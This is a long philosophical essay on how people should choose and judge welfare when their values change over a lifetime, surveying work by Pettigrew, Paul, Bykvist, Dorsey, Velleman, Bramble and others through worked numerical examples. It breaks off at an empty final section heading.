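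| Equal weights, with the later selves' numbers halved | 12 | 10 |
| Equal weights, with each self's scale running from 0 to 1 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, B wins by 16 to 14. If the present self's weight is doubled, A wins by 24 to 20. If the present self has weight w and the others each have weight 1, A scores 10w + 4 and B scores 4w + 12. A therefore wins when w is greater than 4/3, which is when the present self has more than 40% of the total weight.

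In Pettigrew's example, Aneri must choose between joining the police and working in conservation. She gives police work a utility of 3 now but would give it 10 after joining, because the job would change her values. She gives conservation a utility of 5 both now and later. If she ignores her past selves and splits the weight between her present and future selves, she should join the police when her present self gets less than 5/7 of it. A further problem is whether her later values can be used to judge the choice, since they depend on which job she takes.

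The best case for the rule is that it allows compromise. Erik can give little weight to his present love of roller coasters when deciding about a trip at 90, and nobody has to let their values at one age settle everything. But Parfit's objection to prudence also applies here. If the young Russian gives the landowner's wishes any weight, he is giving weight to values he considers corrupt. Pettigrew averages the conflicting values, but a person who thinks her values are *true* may see no reason to do that.

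There is also a technical problem, because the rule's answer can depend on how finely outcomes are divided. In Pettigrew's example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie, without knowing whether she is an introvert. If he treats adopting her as a single outcome, it has a value of 2, and remaining childless has a value of 1. If he treats an introverted and an extroverted Sophie as separate outcomes, adopting has a value of 0. The answers differ because his later values would change along with his beliefs about her. Pettigrew proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of his selves will ever care about. The rule then gives a definite answer, but he has to know a great deal about those selves to use it.

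### Choosing the weights and the scale

Choosing three ages already favours some values over others, even though weighting them equally seems fair because every self is equally a part of her life. Suppose the woman has her young values from 20 until they change, and her later values from then until 80. If every year counts equally, B wins by 320 to 280 if the change comes at 40, and A wins by 360 to 300 if it comes at 50.

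Parfit gives a reason to weight selves unequally. If psychological connections matter and they weaken with time, it can't be irrational to care less about a self to whom one is only weakly connected. This supports giving more weight to nearer selves, but it doesn't determine how much more. In the example, if we discount the selves at 45 and 65 exponentially, A is the better choice at any rate above about 1% a year, and few people could say whether their connection to their later selves fades faster than that.

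Favouring the present self also brings back Strotz's problem. At 25 the woman doubles her present self's weight and chooses A. At 45 she doubles the weight of the self she is then, and B scores 22 to A's 16, so she will switch if she still can. To avoid this she would need weights that stay the same as she ages, such as equal weights, but then she couldn't favour her present self just because it is present.

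The sums also make sense only if the selves' utilities share a scale. Pettigrew compares adding utilities without a shared scale to averaging some temperatures in Celsius with others in Fahrenheit. If we halve all the later selves' numbers, each self ranks the options as before, but A now has the higher sum, 12 to 10.

One solution is to give every self's favourite option a 1 and its least favourite a 0. B then wins by two to one, but this method ignores how strongly each self cares, even though the 25-year-old's values differ by 6 and the others' by only 4. Another solution is to find something that matters equally at every age, such as avoiding a day of toothache, and use it as the unit. This is more promising for one person than for several, because she can remember how much things mattered to her. But her present values may colour her memories, and the importance of a toothache may also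 change.

Ostapiuk concludes that utility can't connect a person's different selves at all. Part of his evidence is that people reverse their choices as a reward gets closer, as in the earlier apple example. These reversals show that people's choices conflict, but not that the strength of their desires can't be compared. The lack of a common unit is better evidence for that.

### Experiences that nobody can value beforehand

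Every weighting needs a number for what the later self will value. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people sometimes can't supply one. Some experiences teach a person what something is like when nothing else could, as when someone who has always been blind sees for the first time. Some also change what she values. Paul thinks that having a child often does both. A woman can't decide whether to have a child by imagining what parenthood would be like for her, because she won't know that until she is a parent.

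A natural reply is to treat this as ordinary uncertainty. She doesn't know how much she would value being a parent, but she can ask parents who resemble her and estimate the chances. If she thinks there is a 70% chance she would value it at 9 and a 30% chance she would value it at 1, its expected value is 6.6, which she can compare with a value of 5 for remaining childless.

Paul objects that choosing this way means relying on other people's reactions in one of the most personal decisions of one's life. She suggests that people choose instead by whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they will become. Her objection is a good reason not to decide by survey alone. But people already rely on others' experience when they choose a career or a cancer treatment, and it is hard to see why doing so must be irrational.

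Another problem with the parents' reports is that parents may say they are glad because parenthood changed their values. Pettigrew discusses a similar worry that Paul and Cass Sunstein raise about nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. If a nudge changes someone's values, her later approval may result from the nudge and so be poor evidence that the nudge was legitimate.

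### How well people foresee their own changes

Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson tested whether people expect to change as much as they do. *The End of History Illusion* (2013) covers more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some described how their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change over the next ten. The researchers compared people's predictions with the reports of people ten years older, such as 25-year-olds' predictions with 35-year-olds' memories.

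At every age, people predicted that they would change less over the next decade than people ten years older reported having changed over the previous one. Older people reported less change than younger ones, but they too expected to change less in future than they had in the past. In another test, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others would pay $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

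The main comparison used different people, and the older ones may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check this for personality, the researchers used a separate study that had measured American adults twice, about ten years apart. The measured changes were close to those the participants remembered, which makes faulty memory a less likely explanation. The researchers had no such check for values and preferences, which matter more to the choice between medicine and music.

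Critics also pointed out that predicting no change can be sensible. Suppose someone is sure she will change, but thinks she is equally likely to become more or less outgoing. Her best single guess is that she will stay the same. Ten years later she knows which way she changed and by how much, so her report will show more change than her prediction did, even though she was under no illusion.

This criticism applies less to the concert prices. A person who doesn't know which band she will like in ten years can still expect her enthusiasm for the current one to fade, so she should offer less for the ticket. But the amounts were hypothetical, and taste in music may change more easily than the wish to be a doctor. The 25-year-old still has some reason to doubt that she will always want what she wants now, and to ask people aged 35 and 45 how much they have changed.

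## Whether changing desires can measure how well a life goes

A person has to choose a career even if she will want something else at 45, and she may later ask how well her life went for her. On the desire theory of welfare, it went well to the extent that she got what she wanted. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, notes that nearly all desire theorists think fulfilling a stronger desire benefits a person more. They agree less about whether how long a person has had the desire also matters.

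A person's desire is fulfilled when what she wanted happens, even if she never finds out. Parfit described an exile who wants his children to live good lives but never hears from them. On the desire theory, his life goes better if they do. The theory also meets a requirement philosophers call *resonance*, that whatever is good for someone must be something she cares about. Chess, for example, doesn't improve the life of someone who has no interest in it, however good a game it is.

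### Brandt's objection

In 1979, the philosopher Richard Brandt called the idea of maximizing the fulfilment of all the desires in a lifetime "unintelligible". *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (Dorsey, 2011) quotes Brandt's example of a six-year-old son who has decided to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Few parents would feel they had to plan for that. Brandt added that adults pay no attention to their own past desires.

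Heathwood discusses a harder case, in which a man has wanted all his life to have rock music at his fiftieth birthday party, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before. Suppose he wanted rock at strength 5 for 40 years, then easy listening at strength 7 for one week. If each desire counts once, easy listening wins by 7 to 5. If we multiply strength by years, rock wins by 200 to about 0.13.

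We could also ignore any desire he no longer has, which again favours easy listening. But then the total to maximize changes whenever his desires do. A friend who booked a rock band a month before the party was maximizing one total, but a week before the party she has a different one to maximize. Parfit's example of the man who stopped caring about Venice raised this problem for choice, and Brandt's objection extends it to welfare. Brandt came to believe that no version of the desire theory could solve the problem.

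### Preferences that depend on the choice

The man's taste in music would have changed whatever he did. In other cases, a person's preferences depend on which option she takes. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who is considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that hers falls short, and prefer to be unmarried. If she stays unmarried, her standards will be lower and she will prefer to be married. Whichever life she leads, she would prefer the other, so we can't tell from her preferences which is better for her.

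Bykvist thinks the problem is more serious, because two natural ways of basing welfare on desire can contradict each other. To show this, he assigns a number to a person's attitude to each possible life, which is positive if she favours the life, negative if she disfavours it, and 0 if she is indifferent. He assumes that her attitudes stay the same throughout any one life. The table applies his numbers to the marriage case and to a variant that changes only the attitudes she would have if married.

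| Case | If she is | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being unmarried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | married | −2 | 0 |
| Original | unmarried | 8 | 6 |
| Variant | married | 0 | −2 |
| Variant | unmarried | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction arises in the variant. Bykvist's first principle is that a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while leading it. She would be indifferent to married life while leading it but would favour unmarried life while leading it, so only unmarried life is good for her. A life that isn't good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so married life is not better for her.

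His second principle, Dominance, is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, then the preferred life is better for her. In the variant, she prefers being married in both cases, rating it 0 against −2 in one and 8 against 6 in the other. Dominance therefore implies that married life is better for her, which contradicts the previous result.

Bykvist accepts that full information could make a person's preferences at different times agree when her desires depend on their own persistence. Someone who learned that she wouldn't enjoy marriage, for example, might stop wanting it. But he points out that ideals usually don't depend on their own persistence. A person who wants to be honest in ten years' time wants this even if she will by then have become dishonest and stopped caring.

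Another option is to judge the lives by the preferences she actually has. If these are the preferences she has in the life she ends up leading, then which life is better depends on which she chooses, and she would have to predict her choice before she could use the theory to make it.

Economists might prefer to keep Dominance and drop the idea that a life can be good in itself, leaving only comparisons. But Dominance can produce a circle when there are three lives. Suppose the woman would rank them as follows:

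- while leading life A: C, then A, then B
- while leading life B: A, then B, then C
- while leading life C: B, then C, then A

Suppose a person's ranking of three possible lives, A, B and C, depends on which one she is leading. She prefers A to B whether she is leading A or B, so A is better than B. For the same reason, B is better than C and C is better than A. Her ranking in each life is coherent, but the resulting order of the lives is circular.

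### Judging a life from inside it

Bykvist rejects Dominance. He proposes that we compare her attitude to each life *while she is leading it* and ignore what she would think of a life she isn't leading. In the original marriage case, these attitudes are −2 for married life and 6 for unmarried life, so she is better off unmarried. In the variant they are 0 and 6, with the same result. The answer doesn't depend on which life she chooses. Pettigrew's weighted average, by contrast, uses her present values to evaluate every option.

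The rule requires us to compare how strongly two possible selves favour their lives. Bykvist thinks people make such comparisons all the time, as when someone says Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Even without a common scale of strength, we could rank a life a person would favour above one she would be indifferent to, and both above one she would disfavour.

Adapted preferences are a harder test. Suppose a university rejects all women, and a woman who wanted to be a doctor becomes a clerk. She stops wanting what she can't have, and comes to favour her life with a strength of 8. As a doctor, she would have had higher expectations and favoured her life with a strength of 6. On Bykvist's rule, the clerk's life is better for her. If she had adapted less and favoured the clerk's life with a strength of 4, the doctor's life would have been better. So on this rule, the more thoroughly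 she gives up her ambitions, the less the university seems to have harmed her.

Bykvist could reply that he counts only desires that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and that her contentment as a clerk doesn't qualify. But his model requires an attitude to every life. If we discard her contentment, we have to replace it with what she would have felt if she had not adapted, which is the attitude of a self who isn't leading that life. We would also need to say which adaptations to discard. A pianist who injures a hand and comes to love teaching has adapted too, and few people would ignore her happiness.

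He also limits his conclusion to lives that are equally worth leading by some objective standard. Someone could therefore say that a life in medicine is more worthwhile. That may be right, but it relies on something other than the woman's desires.

### Wanting a thing at one time and getting it at another

Bykvist leaves aside changes of attitude within a life. Dorsey imagines that in January 2010 he wants to climb Mount Everest in 2012. He loses the desire in 2011, but circumstances then force him to climb it anyway. If the climb benefits him, it is unclear whether it makes 2010 or 2012 a better year for him.

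On the time-of-fulfilment view, a person benefits when the thing she wanted happens. On the time-of-desire view, which Dorsey defends, she benefits while she has the desire, even if the thing happens years later. On concurrentism, which Chris Heathwood proposed in 2005, she benefits only while she has both the desire and the thing she wants. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, agrees with Dorsey that she benefits while she has the desire, but only if the thing has already happened or is happening then. So a desire about the past can benefit her, but a desire about the future can't if she loses it before it is fulfilled.

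Suppose a woman of 25 wants, with a strength of 6, to play in a famous concert hall. She later loses interest, but at 45 she plays there because a choir needs a pianist for a concert. At 65 she takes up music again and wants, with a strength of 2, to have played well that night. She did play well, although she no longer remembers it.

| View | Desire at 25 | Desire at 65 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
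| Time of fulfilment | benefit at 45 | benefit at 45 | 8 |
| Time of desire | benefit at 25 | benefit at 65 | 8 |
| Concurrentism | no benefit | no benefit | 0 |
| Choo's view | no benefit | benefit at 65 | 2 |

These totals count each fulfilled desire once, weighted by its strength. Dorsey would give more weight to a desire she held for longer, because fulfilling it improves more of her life.

The time-of-fulfilment view has few defenders. It places both benefits at age 45, when she cares about neither the hall nor how well she plays, and so conflicts with resonance. Concurrentism avoids this, but it rules out any benefit from an ambition fulfilled after she has lost it. Dorsey objects that desire theorists already accept that events far away can benefit someone who never hears of them, as with the exile's children. He sees no reason to treat distance in time differently.

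The philosopher Ben Bradley replied that distance in time differs from distance in space, because people are well or badly off at particular times but not at particular places. Choo answers that this difference bears on *when* someone benefits, not on *whether* she can benefit from something distant. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a version of concurrentism on which a person must also be aware of getting what she wants in order to benefit. This would remove the puzzle about distance, but it would also mean that the exile gains nothing from his children's good lives.

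### Benefits that arrive before the event

The time-of-desire view counts every fulfilled desire, but it implies that a concert at 45 can make a woman better off at 25. Donald Bruckner, who defends a similar view in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, argues that this doesn't require the future to cause anything in the past. A shooting becomes a killing only if the victim later dies, but the death doesn't change what happened when the gun was fired. Choo is unconvinced because he thinks a desire is unfulfilled until the desired thing happens, just as a lecturer whose university will approve her for tenure next month doesn't have tenure today.

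Another of Bradley's objections concerns Kate, a pianist who practises throughout September for a concert at the end of the month. We would normally say that she sacrifices her welfare early in the month for a benefit later. On Dorsey's view, if she wanted the concert to go well more than she wanted to see her friends, its success made early September good for her overall. Dorsey replies that she still gave up evenings she would have enjoyed, and that this is enough to count as a sacrifice.

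Dorsey has more trouble with a case about Alzheimer's disease. At 30, a man wants never to get it. In one life he gets it at 50, and in another at 79. In both he loses the desire when he falls ill, and dies at 80. The illness frustrates a desire he held for 20 years in the first life and 49 years in the second, so Dorsey's view seems to imply that the second life is worse, although the man is ill for one year instead of 30. Dorsey answers that people also want any illness to be short, and that a man with the disease has many other desires that it frustrates. If we remove all of these desires from the case, Dorsey finds it not so implausible that the second life is worse. Many readers will find this harder to accept than he does.

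The view also seems to imply that people should act for the sake of their past selves. If someone strongly wanted yesterday to play the organ today but is now slightly averse to it, playing would raise his lifetime welfare. Dorsey suggests that prudence may require us to consider only present and future benefits. He compares this with sending a joke book back in time to one's 12-year-old self, who would laugh at it more. A person who cares more about her future than her past would keep the book, and her choice would not count against the view that welfare consists in pleasure. This reply works, but it means that someone could act prudently and still make her life as a whole go worse.

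In Brandt's example, a six-year-old boy wants to ride a roller coaster when he is 50. Dorsey thinks a desire like this is normally conditional on the boy still having it at 50. If it isn't, and his father somehow knows that he will be indifferent to the ride by then, Dorsey thinks arranging the ride still makes the boy better off at six.

### Desires about the past

Choo supports his view with two principles: a person can't benefit from something at a time when she doesn't want it, and she can't benefit from it until all the conditions for the benefit have been met, including that the thing has happened. At 25 the woman wants to play in the hall but hasn't yet done so, and at 45 she plays there but doesn't want to, so she doesn't satisfy both principles at either age. She does at 65, because the good performance she now wants has already happened.

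Eden Lin has proposed that a person benefits either when she has a desire or when it is fulfilled, whichever is later. Lin would place the benefits at 45 and 65. Choo objects that by 45 she no longer cares, and *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* argues that Lin's proposal also gives implausible answers about how large the benefits are.

Choo's principles show only that there is no *time* at which she benefits from the desire she had at 25. To conclude that she doesn't benefit at all, he also has to rule out benefits that belong to no particular time, a kind of benefit Bramble would accept. Choo rejects them partly because people commonly say that someone had a good day or a bad year. He also appeals to the case of Gary, who wants at 21 to live in Japan but loses interest before his company sends him there at 30. Choo thinks living there does nothing for Gary's welfare, though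 he reports that not everyone shares his reactions to such cases.

His view also seems to make some benefits too easy to get. A woman of 65 can't change whether she became a doctor, but if she came to want her life to have gone as it did, she would gain a fulfilled desire for every event she endorsed. Concurrentism has a similar problem with people who come to want what they already have. In both cases, a theorist could exclude desires that people acquire in order to have them fulfilled, but would then have to decide again which adaptations count.

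### Giving more weight to lasting desires

Even when a person still has a desire at the time it is fulfilled, its strength then may be a poor guide to how much it matters to her. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, compares a driver's sudden, intense desire to shout at another motorist with a writer's moderate desire, held for years, to finish a book. If only strength at the moment of fulfilment counts, the driver gains more by shouting than the writer gains by finishing. On the same view, if the writer's desire weakens just before the last page, finishing does her much less good than it would have a few minutes earlier.

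Heathwood suggested treating a lasting desire as a series of momentary ones, each with its own strength. Mariqueo-Russell replies that this favours activities over achievements. If each moment lasts one second, playing a 90-minute football match fulfils 5,400 desires to play, while reaching the summit of Everest fulfils one.

On a *stability-adjusted* theory, the benefit of satisfying a desire increases with how long the person has it and with its average strength over that time. Multiplying strength by time would give too much weight to duration. If the driver's desire has a strength of 9 and lasts ten minutes, and the writer's has a strength of 4 and lasts five years, finishing the book would be worth more than 100,000 times as much as shouting. Mariqueo-Russell therefore proposes that each extra unit of time should add less than the one before, perhaps eventually nothing.

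Different ways of doing this give different answers, and there are many. Suppose we multiply average strength by log₂(1 + t), where t is the desire's duration. If we measure t in units of ten minutes, the driver gets 9 and the writer about 72, or 8 times as much. If we measure it in single minutes, the writer gets only 2.7 times as much as the driver. The book ranks first either way, but the choice of unit could change the result of a sum over a whole life.

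One objection to the theory is that it seems to reward delay. A thirsty person who waits an hour before drinking has wanted the drink for longer, so it should do her more good. Mariqueo-Russell replies that waiting also frustrates her desire to be free of discomfort, and that a desire for something *now* does harm for as long as it goes unfulfilled. A desire to take a walk at any time before sunset is different, because nothing frustrates it until the sun goes down. Mariqueo-Russell accepts that waiting increases the benefit in that case. This is rather odd for a walk, though it is plausible for a lifelong ambition to climb Everest, which may become part of who someone is.

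A second objection compares two desires that last equally long and have the same average strength, but one triples in strength before it is fulfilled while the other shrinks to a third. The theory gives them equal value, though many people would say the growing desire matters more. Mariqueo-Russell suggests that fulfilling the growing desire usually feels better, and that people also want to feel good, so the extra benefit comes from that separate desire.

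This leaves open what to play at the birthday party. On one version of the theory, the man benefits more from rock, even though he no longer wants it, because his desire for it was strong on average and lasted for decades. Another version also requires that he still have the desire, so only easy listening benefits him, and not by much, since he has wanted it for only a week. Mariqueo-Russell remains neutral between the two.

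### Counting values instead of desires

Some philosophers would not count most fleeting desires when judging how well a life goes. On Jason Raibley's value-fulfilment theory, a person's welfare depends mainly on whether she realizes her values, the things she favours and stably identifies with. She approves of favouring them, sees them as part of who she wants to be, and treats them as reasons for action. A recovering gambler's urge to bet fails this test, so giving in to it does him no good even for a moment.

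Mariqueo-Russell objects that babies and many animals can fare well or badly although they have no values in this sense, so the theory needs a second source of welfare for them. The desire theory can also explain why addiction is bad. A gambler who places a bet fulfils one desire, but his losses frustrate many others, such as his desire to pay his rent. An addiction that causes no such losses and gives no pleasure is harder to explain. Mariqueo-Russell admits that it seems counterintuitive that feeding such an addiction benefits anyone, but expects most people who have one to want to be rid of it.

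Raibley's theory excludes whims, but for someone planning over decades, the most troubling changes are often changes of values. Parfit's young Russian identified completely with his socialist ideals, and the landowner he became may identify just as completely with his estates. Both sets of values would then pass Raibley's test, so we still have to decide how much each counts and whether it matters that he no longer holds the first.

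### What a definite total costs

Brandt was too pessimistic if he meant that changing desires leave nothing definite to maximize. Concurrentism gives a definite total if we can measure the strength of desires at every age on one scale, a problem that Pettigrew's weights also raised. Its drawback is that a woman who works toward something for twenty years and stops wanting it a week before she gets it gains nothing from getting it. Choo's view has the same drawback, although the woman can gain something if she later comes to care about what she did.

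The time-of-desire view counts those twenty years of ambition, but nobody can work out how well off she is at 25 until every desire she has at that age has been fulfilled or frustrated, which may be after her death. A stability-adjusted total can't be calculated at the time either, because a desire's average strength isn't known until she loses the desire or dies. Someone also has to choose a formula for duration. The value-fulfilment theory needs a way to combine values with whatever else contributes to welfare.

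Bykvist's rule gives a definite ranking of whole lives if the person's attitude to each life would never change. If she would favour life as a musician with a strength of 8 from age 20 to 40 and disfavour it with a strength of 2 from age 40 to 80, the rule also needs a way to combine these attitudes. Bykvist suggests that a life can be good if the periods in which she favours it make up for the others. Multiplying each strength by the number of years gives 160 − 80 = 80, so the life is good on balance, but this assumes that welfare at different times can be added up.

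## Whether a whole life has a level of welfare

Bykvist's way of judging a life that someone favours at some ages and disfavours at others assumes that welfare at different times adds up. On the additive view, as Bramble describes it, if we plot a person's welfare against her age, her lifetime welfare is the area under the curve.

Suppose one woman's four adult decades score 2, 4, 6 and 8, and another's score 8, 6, 4 and 2. Both lives total 20, so on the additive view they were equally good for the women who lived them. Many people think the first woman had the better life.

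### Adding up the decades

A sum requires a zero point. According to Cullity's (2005) review of John Broome's *Weighing Lives*, Broome sets zero at the level where living on would be neither better nor worse for a person. A fifth decade at 1 would then raise either woman's total to 21, and one at −1 would lower it to 19. Broome offers the sum only as a "default theory" and points out where someone might want to revise it.

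The main assumption behind the sum is *separability of times*. If two lives differ only in certain decades, then which life is better doesn't depend on what the decades they share are like. Someone who likes a life to move steadily in one direction violates this assumption. She prefers 2, 4, 6, 8 to 2, 6, 4, 8, and she prefers 8, 6, 4, 2 to 8, 4, 6, 2. The first and last decades are the same within each pair, so separability requires her to order the middle decades the same way in both. But she wants the 4 before the 6 in the first pair and the 6 before the 4 in the second.

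Given some technical assumptions, separability implies that we can value a life by giving each decade a value and adding these up. The decades don't have to count equally, so separability is compatible with Michael Slote's view that the prime of life matters most. He could count one decade double. To get 20 for both women, we also have to assume that a unit of welfare counts the same at every age and at every level.

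Broome (1992) calls a related assumption the principle of temporal good, which says that the good of a life is the aggregate of the good at particular times. Two gambles over a life of two decades show how much this assumes. In the first, a coin toss decides whether the person gets 8 in both decades or 2 in both. In the second, it decides whether she gets 8 and then 2, or 2 and then 8. Each decade has an even chance of 8 or 2 in both gambles, so if only the good at each time matters, the gambles are equally good. But someone might prefer the second because it guarantees one good decade, and that guarantee isn't a feature of either decade by itself.

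Broome rejects separability of times for whole populations, even though he adds up welfare within a life. *The value of living longer* compares two populations that each have exactly two people alive at any time, all equally well off, except that people in one live twice as long. The populations look the same at any given moment, but most people would say that the longer-lived one is better. Since a single moment doesn't show how long people live, Broome prefers to value each life first and then combine the lives.

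*Weighing Lives* combines people's lifetime welfare by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's total and adding up the results. The fixed amount is the lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes a population neither better nor worse. Suppose this is 10 and every decade of life scores 5. Over 80 years, a population could consist of two people who each live 80 years and score 40, or four people who each live 40 years and score 20. Both populations total 80, but after the subtraction the long lives are worth 2 × 30 = 60 and the short ones 4 × 10 = 40.

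### The place of a period in a life story

David Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* denies that lifetime welfare is a sum of any kind. Velleman thinks that a person's welfare at a moment depends on her circumstances then, but that the value of a longer period depends on how its events fit together as a story. Later events can change what an earlier one meant, and so what it contributes to her life, without changing how she fared at the time.

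He argues that the additive view treats childhood like a bank account. Every happy year would raise the lowest level a person's life could later fall to, and every miserable year would lower the highest level it could reach. But nobody who reads about a happy childhood in the opening chapters of a biography thinks the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". An additivist can reply that the subject is in fact ahead. A good adulthood would have been just as good after a happy childhood, so someone who was miserable until 15 has lost something she won't get back.

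Velleman doesn't think late success is better just because it is late. He discusses two politicians from Slote: one gains power after years without it, and the other gains it young but soon loses it for good. Velleman imagines asking a politician who knows nothing about his own life whether he would prefer to have his ten good years in his thirties or his fifties. He suspects the man would be indifferent. The man would start to care if he learned that the later success would be the culmination of a long climb and the earlier one would come before a collapse.

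Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on more than whether it gets better or worse over time. The politician's fortunes could improve just as much if he won the lottery and retired, but his years of struggle would then have been pointless. In another example, two people each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happy ones. One divorces and marries someone else, while the other's marriage recovers. If we score the two periods 2 and 8, the scores and their order are the same in both lives. Velleman thinks the life in which the marriage recovers may still be better, because the bad years became the foundation of the good ones. If he is right, no formula that uses only the scores and their order can give the value of a life.

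One additive reply is that the second decade itself is better in one life than in the other. A couple who survived a bad decade may trust each other more and take pride in having stayed together, while the person who divorced may regret the lost years. These feelings occur in the second decade, so perhaps that decade should score 9 in the life with the recovered marriage and 8 in the life with the divorce. Velleman stipulates that the second decade is equally good in both lives, but readers may find it hard to imagine it that way. We could test this by supposing that both people lose all memory of the first decade. Readers who still think the recovered marriage makes for a better life agree with Velleman, while those who no longer care which person stayed married were probably responding to the later feelings.

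Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, suggests another way to keep the sum. He starts from "basics", the things that are good or bad for a person in themselves, such as episodes of pleasure and pain. The value of a time comes from the basics at that time, and the value of a life comes from all the basics in it. He notes that people who prefer lives that get better over time can count states that last for many years as basics. Rescuing a failing marriage might then be worth 1, bringing that life's total to 2 + 8 + 1 = 11.

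This makes lifetime welfare a sum again, but not a sum of welfare at each time, because the extra 1 doesn't belong to either decade. The view also rules out very little if we can add a new basic whenever we dislike the total. The underlying disagreement is over whether anything that spans many years is good for a person beyond what it does for her at each moment.

### Rising and falling lives

Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, examines the hypothesis that lives are better when momentary welfare slopes upward. Like Velleman, he thinks the slope matters only as a sign that the events of the life are related in valuable ways. Other philosophers think improvement is good in itself, and still others think the end of a life counts for more. The table applies simple versions of these ideas to the two women.

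| Rule | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 20 | 20 |
| Third decade counts double | 26 | 24 |
| Last decade counts double | 28 | 22 |
| Sum plus half the rise from first decade to last | 23 | 17 |

A bonus for improvement is awkward because making the beginning of a life worse increases the bonus. If the bonus is k times the rise from the first decade to the last, lowering the first decade by 1 takes 1 from the sum and adds k to the bonus. When k is less than 1, this always makes the life worse overall, but a parent who accepted the rule would still see some reason to give her child a duller childhood, and few parents would see any.

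The algebra also shows that this bonus has little to do with shape. It is equivalent to counting early welfare for less and late welfare for more, with the first decade multiplied by 1 − k and the last by 1 + k. The version that gives extra weight only to the last decade also favours the rising life, and it provides no reason to spoil a childhood. It fits the common wish to die without pain, even among people who accept painful weeks earlier in life. But it can't explain Velleman's marriages, because those lives end equally well.

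### A better period in a worse life

Most people in this debate, including those who deny that lifetime welfare is the sum of welfare at each moment, accept that if two lives are the same except that one goes better during some period, that life is better overall. Some cases cast doubt on even this weaker claim.

Suppose a woman spends a happy summer teaching a shy boy to speak in public. In another possible life, she spends that summer bored at home, and everything else is the same. Thirty years later, in both lives, the boy has become a demagogue who persecutes her people. In the first life, she has forgotten him and never realizes that he was her pupil. She had a better summer in that life, but she would be horrified if she knew whom she had taught. Arguably, the happy summer makes her life as a whole worse.

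Someone could defend the weaker claim by saying that the summer was bad for her after all, because of what the boy became. But then her welfare that summer would depend on events thirty years later, and nobody could say how well they are doing now without waiting to see what happens. Dorsey's view of when fulfilled desires benefit people has the same drawback.

A simpler defence is that the summer was good for her and made her life slightly better. She never felt the horror, and we may be bothered by the moral ugliness of the connection rather than by any harm to her. This is a strong reply to the case of the demagogue. It would be weaker if the better period had deprived her of something she cared about, such as having earned her later success through hardship.

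### Bramble's argument from reasons

Bramble agrees with Velleman that lifetime welfare isn't built out of momentary welfare, because he thinks there is no momentary welfare. Bramble (2021), in *Précis of The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, gives two arguments. Rosati (2021), in *The Normative Significance of Temporal Well-Being*, sets out the first in three steps:

1. Genuine welfare matters in itself and gives people reasons to act.
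2. Only lifetime welfare matters in itself and gives people reasons to act.
3. So only lifetime welfare is genuine welfare.

The argument depends almost entirely on the second step. Bramble supports it by describing what parents want for a newborn. They want the child's whole life to go well, and they care about her teenage years only as part of that life. They don't want a happy childhood as a benefit separate from the good life that includes it. If periods mattered in themselves, he thinks, we would have to count the same happiness repeatedly. The first woman would have 20 for her life, another 20 for its decades, and more for each year and each second.

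Bradley replies that value doesn't work this way. If two people each have happiness worth 10, the pair has 20. We don't add that 20 to the two 10s and get 40, because the 20 is made up of the 10s. Likewise, her decades and her life consist of the same pleasures and pains, and we should count those only once.

Bramble anticipates this reply. He says that even if lifetime welfare is made out of momentary welfare, it might have been made out of something else, and then the moments wouldn't have mattered. He concludes that our reasons ultimately come from the lifetime total. Bradley thinks that if a theory of welfare is true, it couldn't have been false. He adds that even if it could have been false, this wouldn't show that moments don't matter as things are.

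Bramble also describes a dying man who could take a drug to be more comfortable, but who has opposed its use for most of his life. Bramble thinks the man has most reason to refuse, even though the drug would make his last months better. If periods mattered in themselves, some improvement in those months should be worth having a worse life as a whole. Rosati answers that the man is choosing between comfort and a commitment that gives his life meaning, and that this choice would be hard even if he thought only about the next month.

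She also asks how a period could affect the value of a life if it had no value of its own. The years of a happy marriage are part of what makes a life good, not a means to a good life in the way that a salary is. A mother has reason to prevent her child's death, and to mourn it, without first considering how it affects the value of her own life as a whole.

These replies seem right. Bramble has shown that we shouldn't add the value of a life to the value of its parts, but additivists never proposed to do that.

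### Whether anyone can define welfare at a moment

Bramble's second argument is that nobody has a credible theory of welfare at a moment. If welfare is pleasure, a moment with no duration is too short to contain any. If a moment has some duration, someone has to say how long it is, and he thinks every answer causes problems.

Other theories count achievement, knowledge or getting what one wants as part of welfare. Bramble assumes that welfare at a moment can depend only on how the world is at that moment. A runner who breaks the tape has achieved something only because of the race she has just run, so that instant by itself contains no achievement. Bramble thinks his assumption rules out these other theories too.

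The problem with pleasure may not be serious. A car covers no distance in an instant, but it still has a speed, which physicists define by the distance it covers over shorter and shorter intervals around that instant. We could define welfare at noon in a similar way, or talk about welfare over a minute instead. Neither would help someone who wants achievement to count at an instant, but that person can reject Bramble's assumption and say that welfare at an instant can depend on the past, since the runner has already trained when she crosses the line.

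Bradley (2016), in *Well-Being at a Time*, suggests that on a desire theory there may not be much welfare at single moments, since people often need a longer stretch of time to get what they want. He isn't sure that this counts against the theory. He is more troubled by the case of a baseball fan who wants the Yankees to win the World Series, but is stranded in Antarctica and doesn't know what month it is. On the desire theories he finds most plausible, the month determines whether the win benefits the fan now, which seems wrong to him. He thinks such cases suggest that what matters at a time is enjoyment. Bramble's argument raises difficulties for some theories of momentary welfare, but a theory based on enjoyment can withstand it.

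Bramble's own view has a similar problem. He allows that pleasures may make a life better, but he thinks they have no value for the person at the time. Bradley asks why adding things that are worthless in themselves should improve a life.

### Reagan's question and equality between ages

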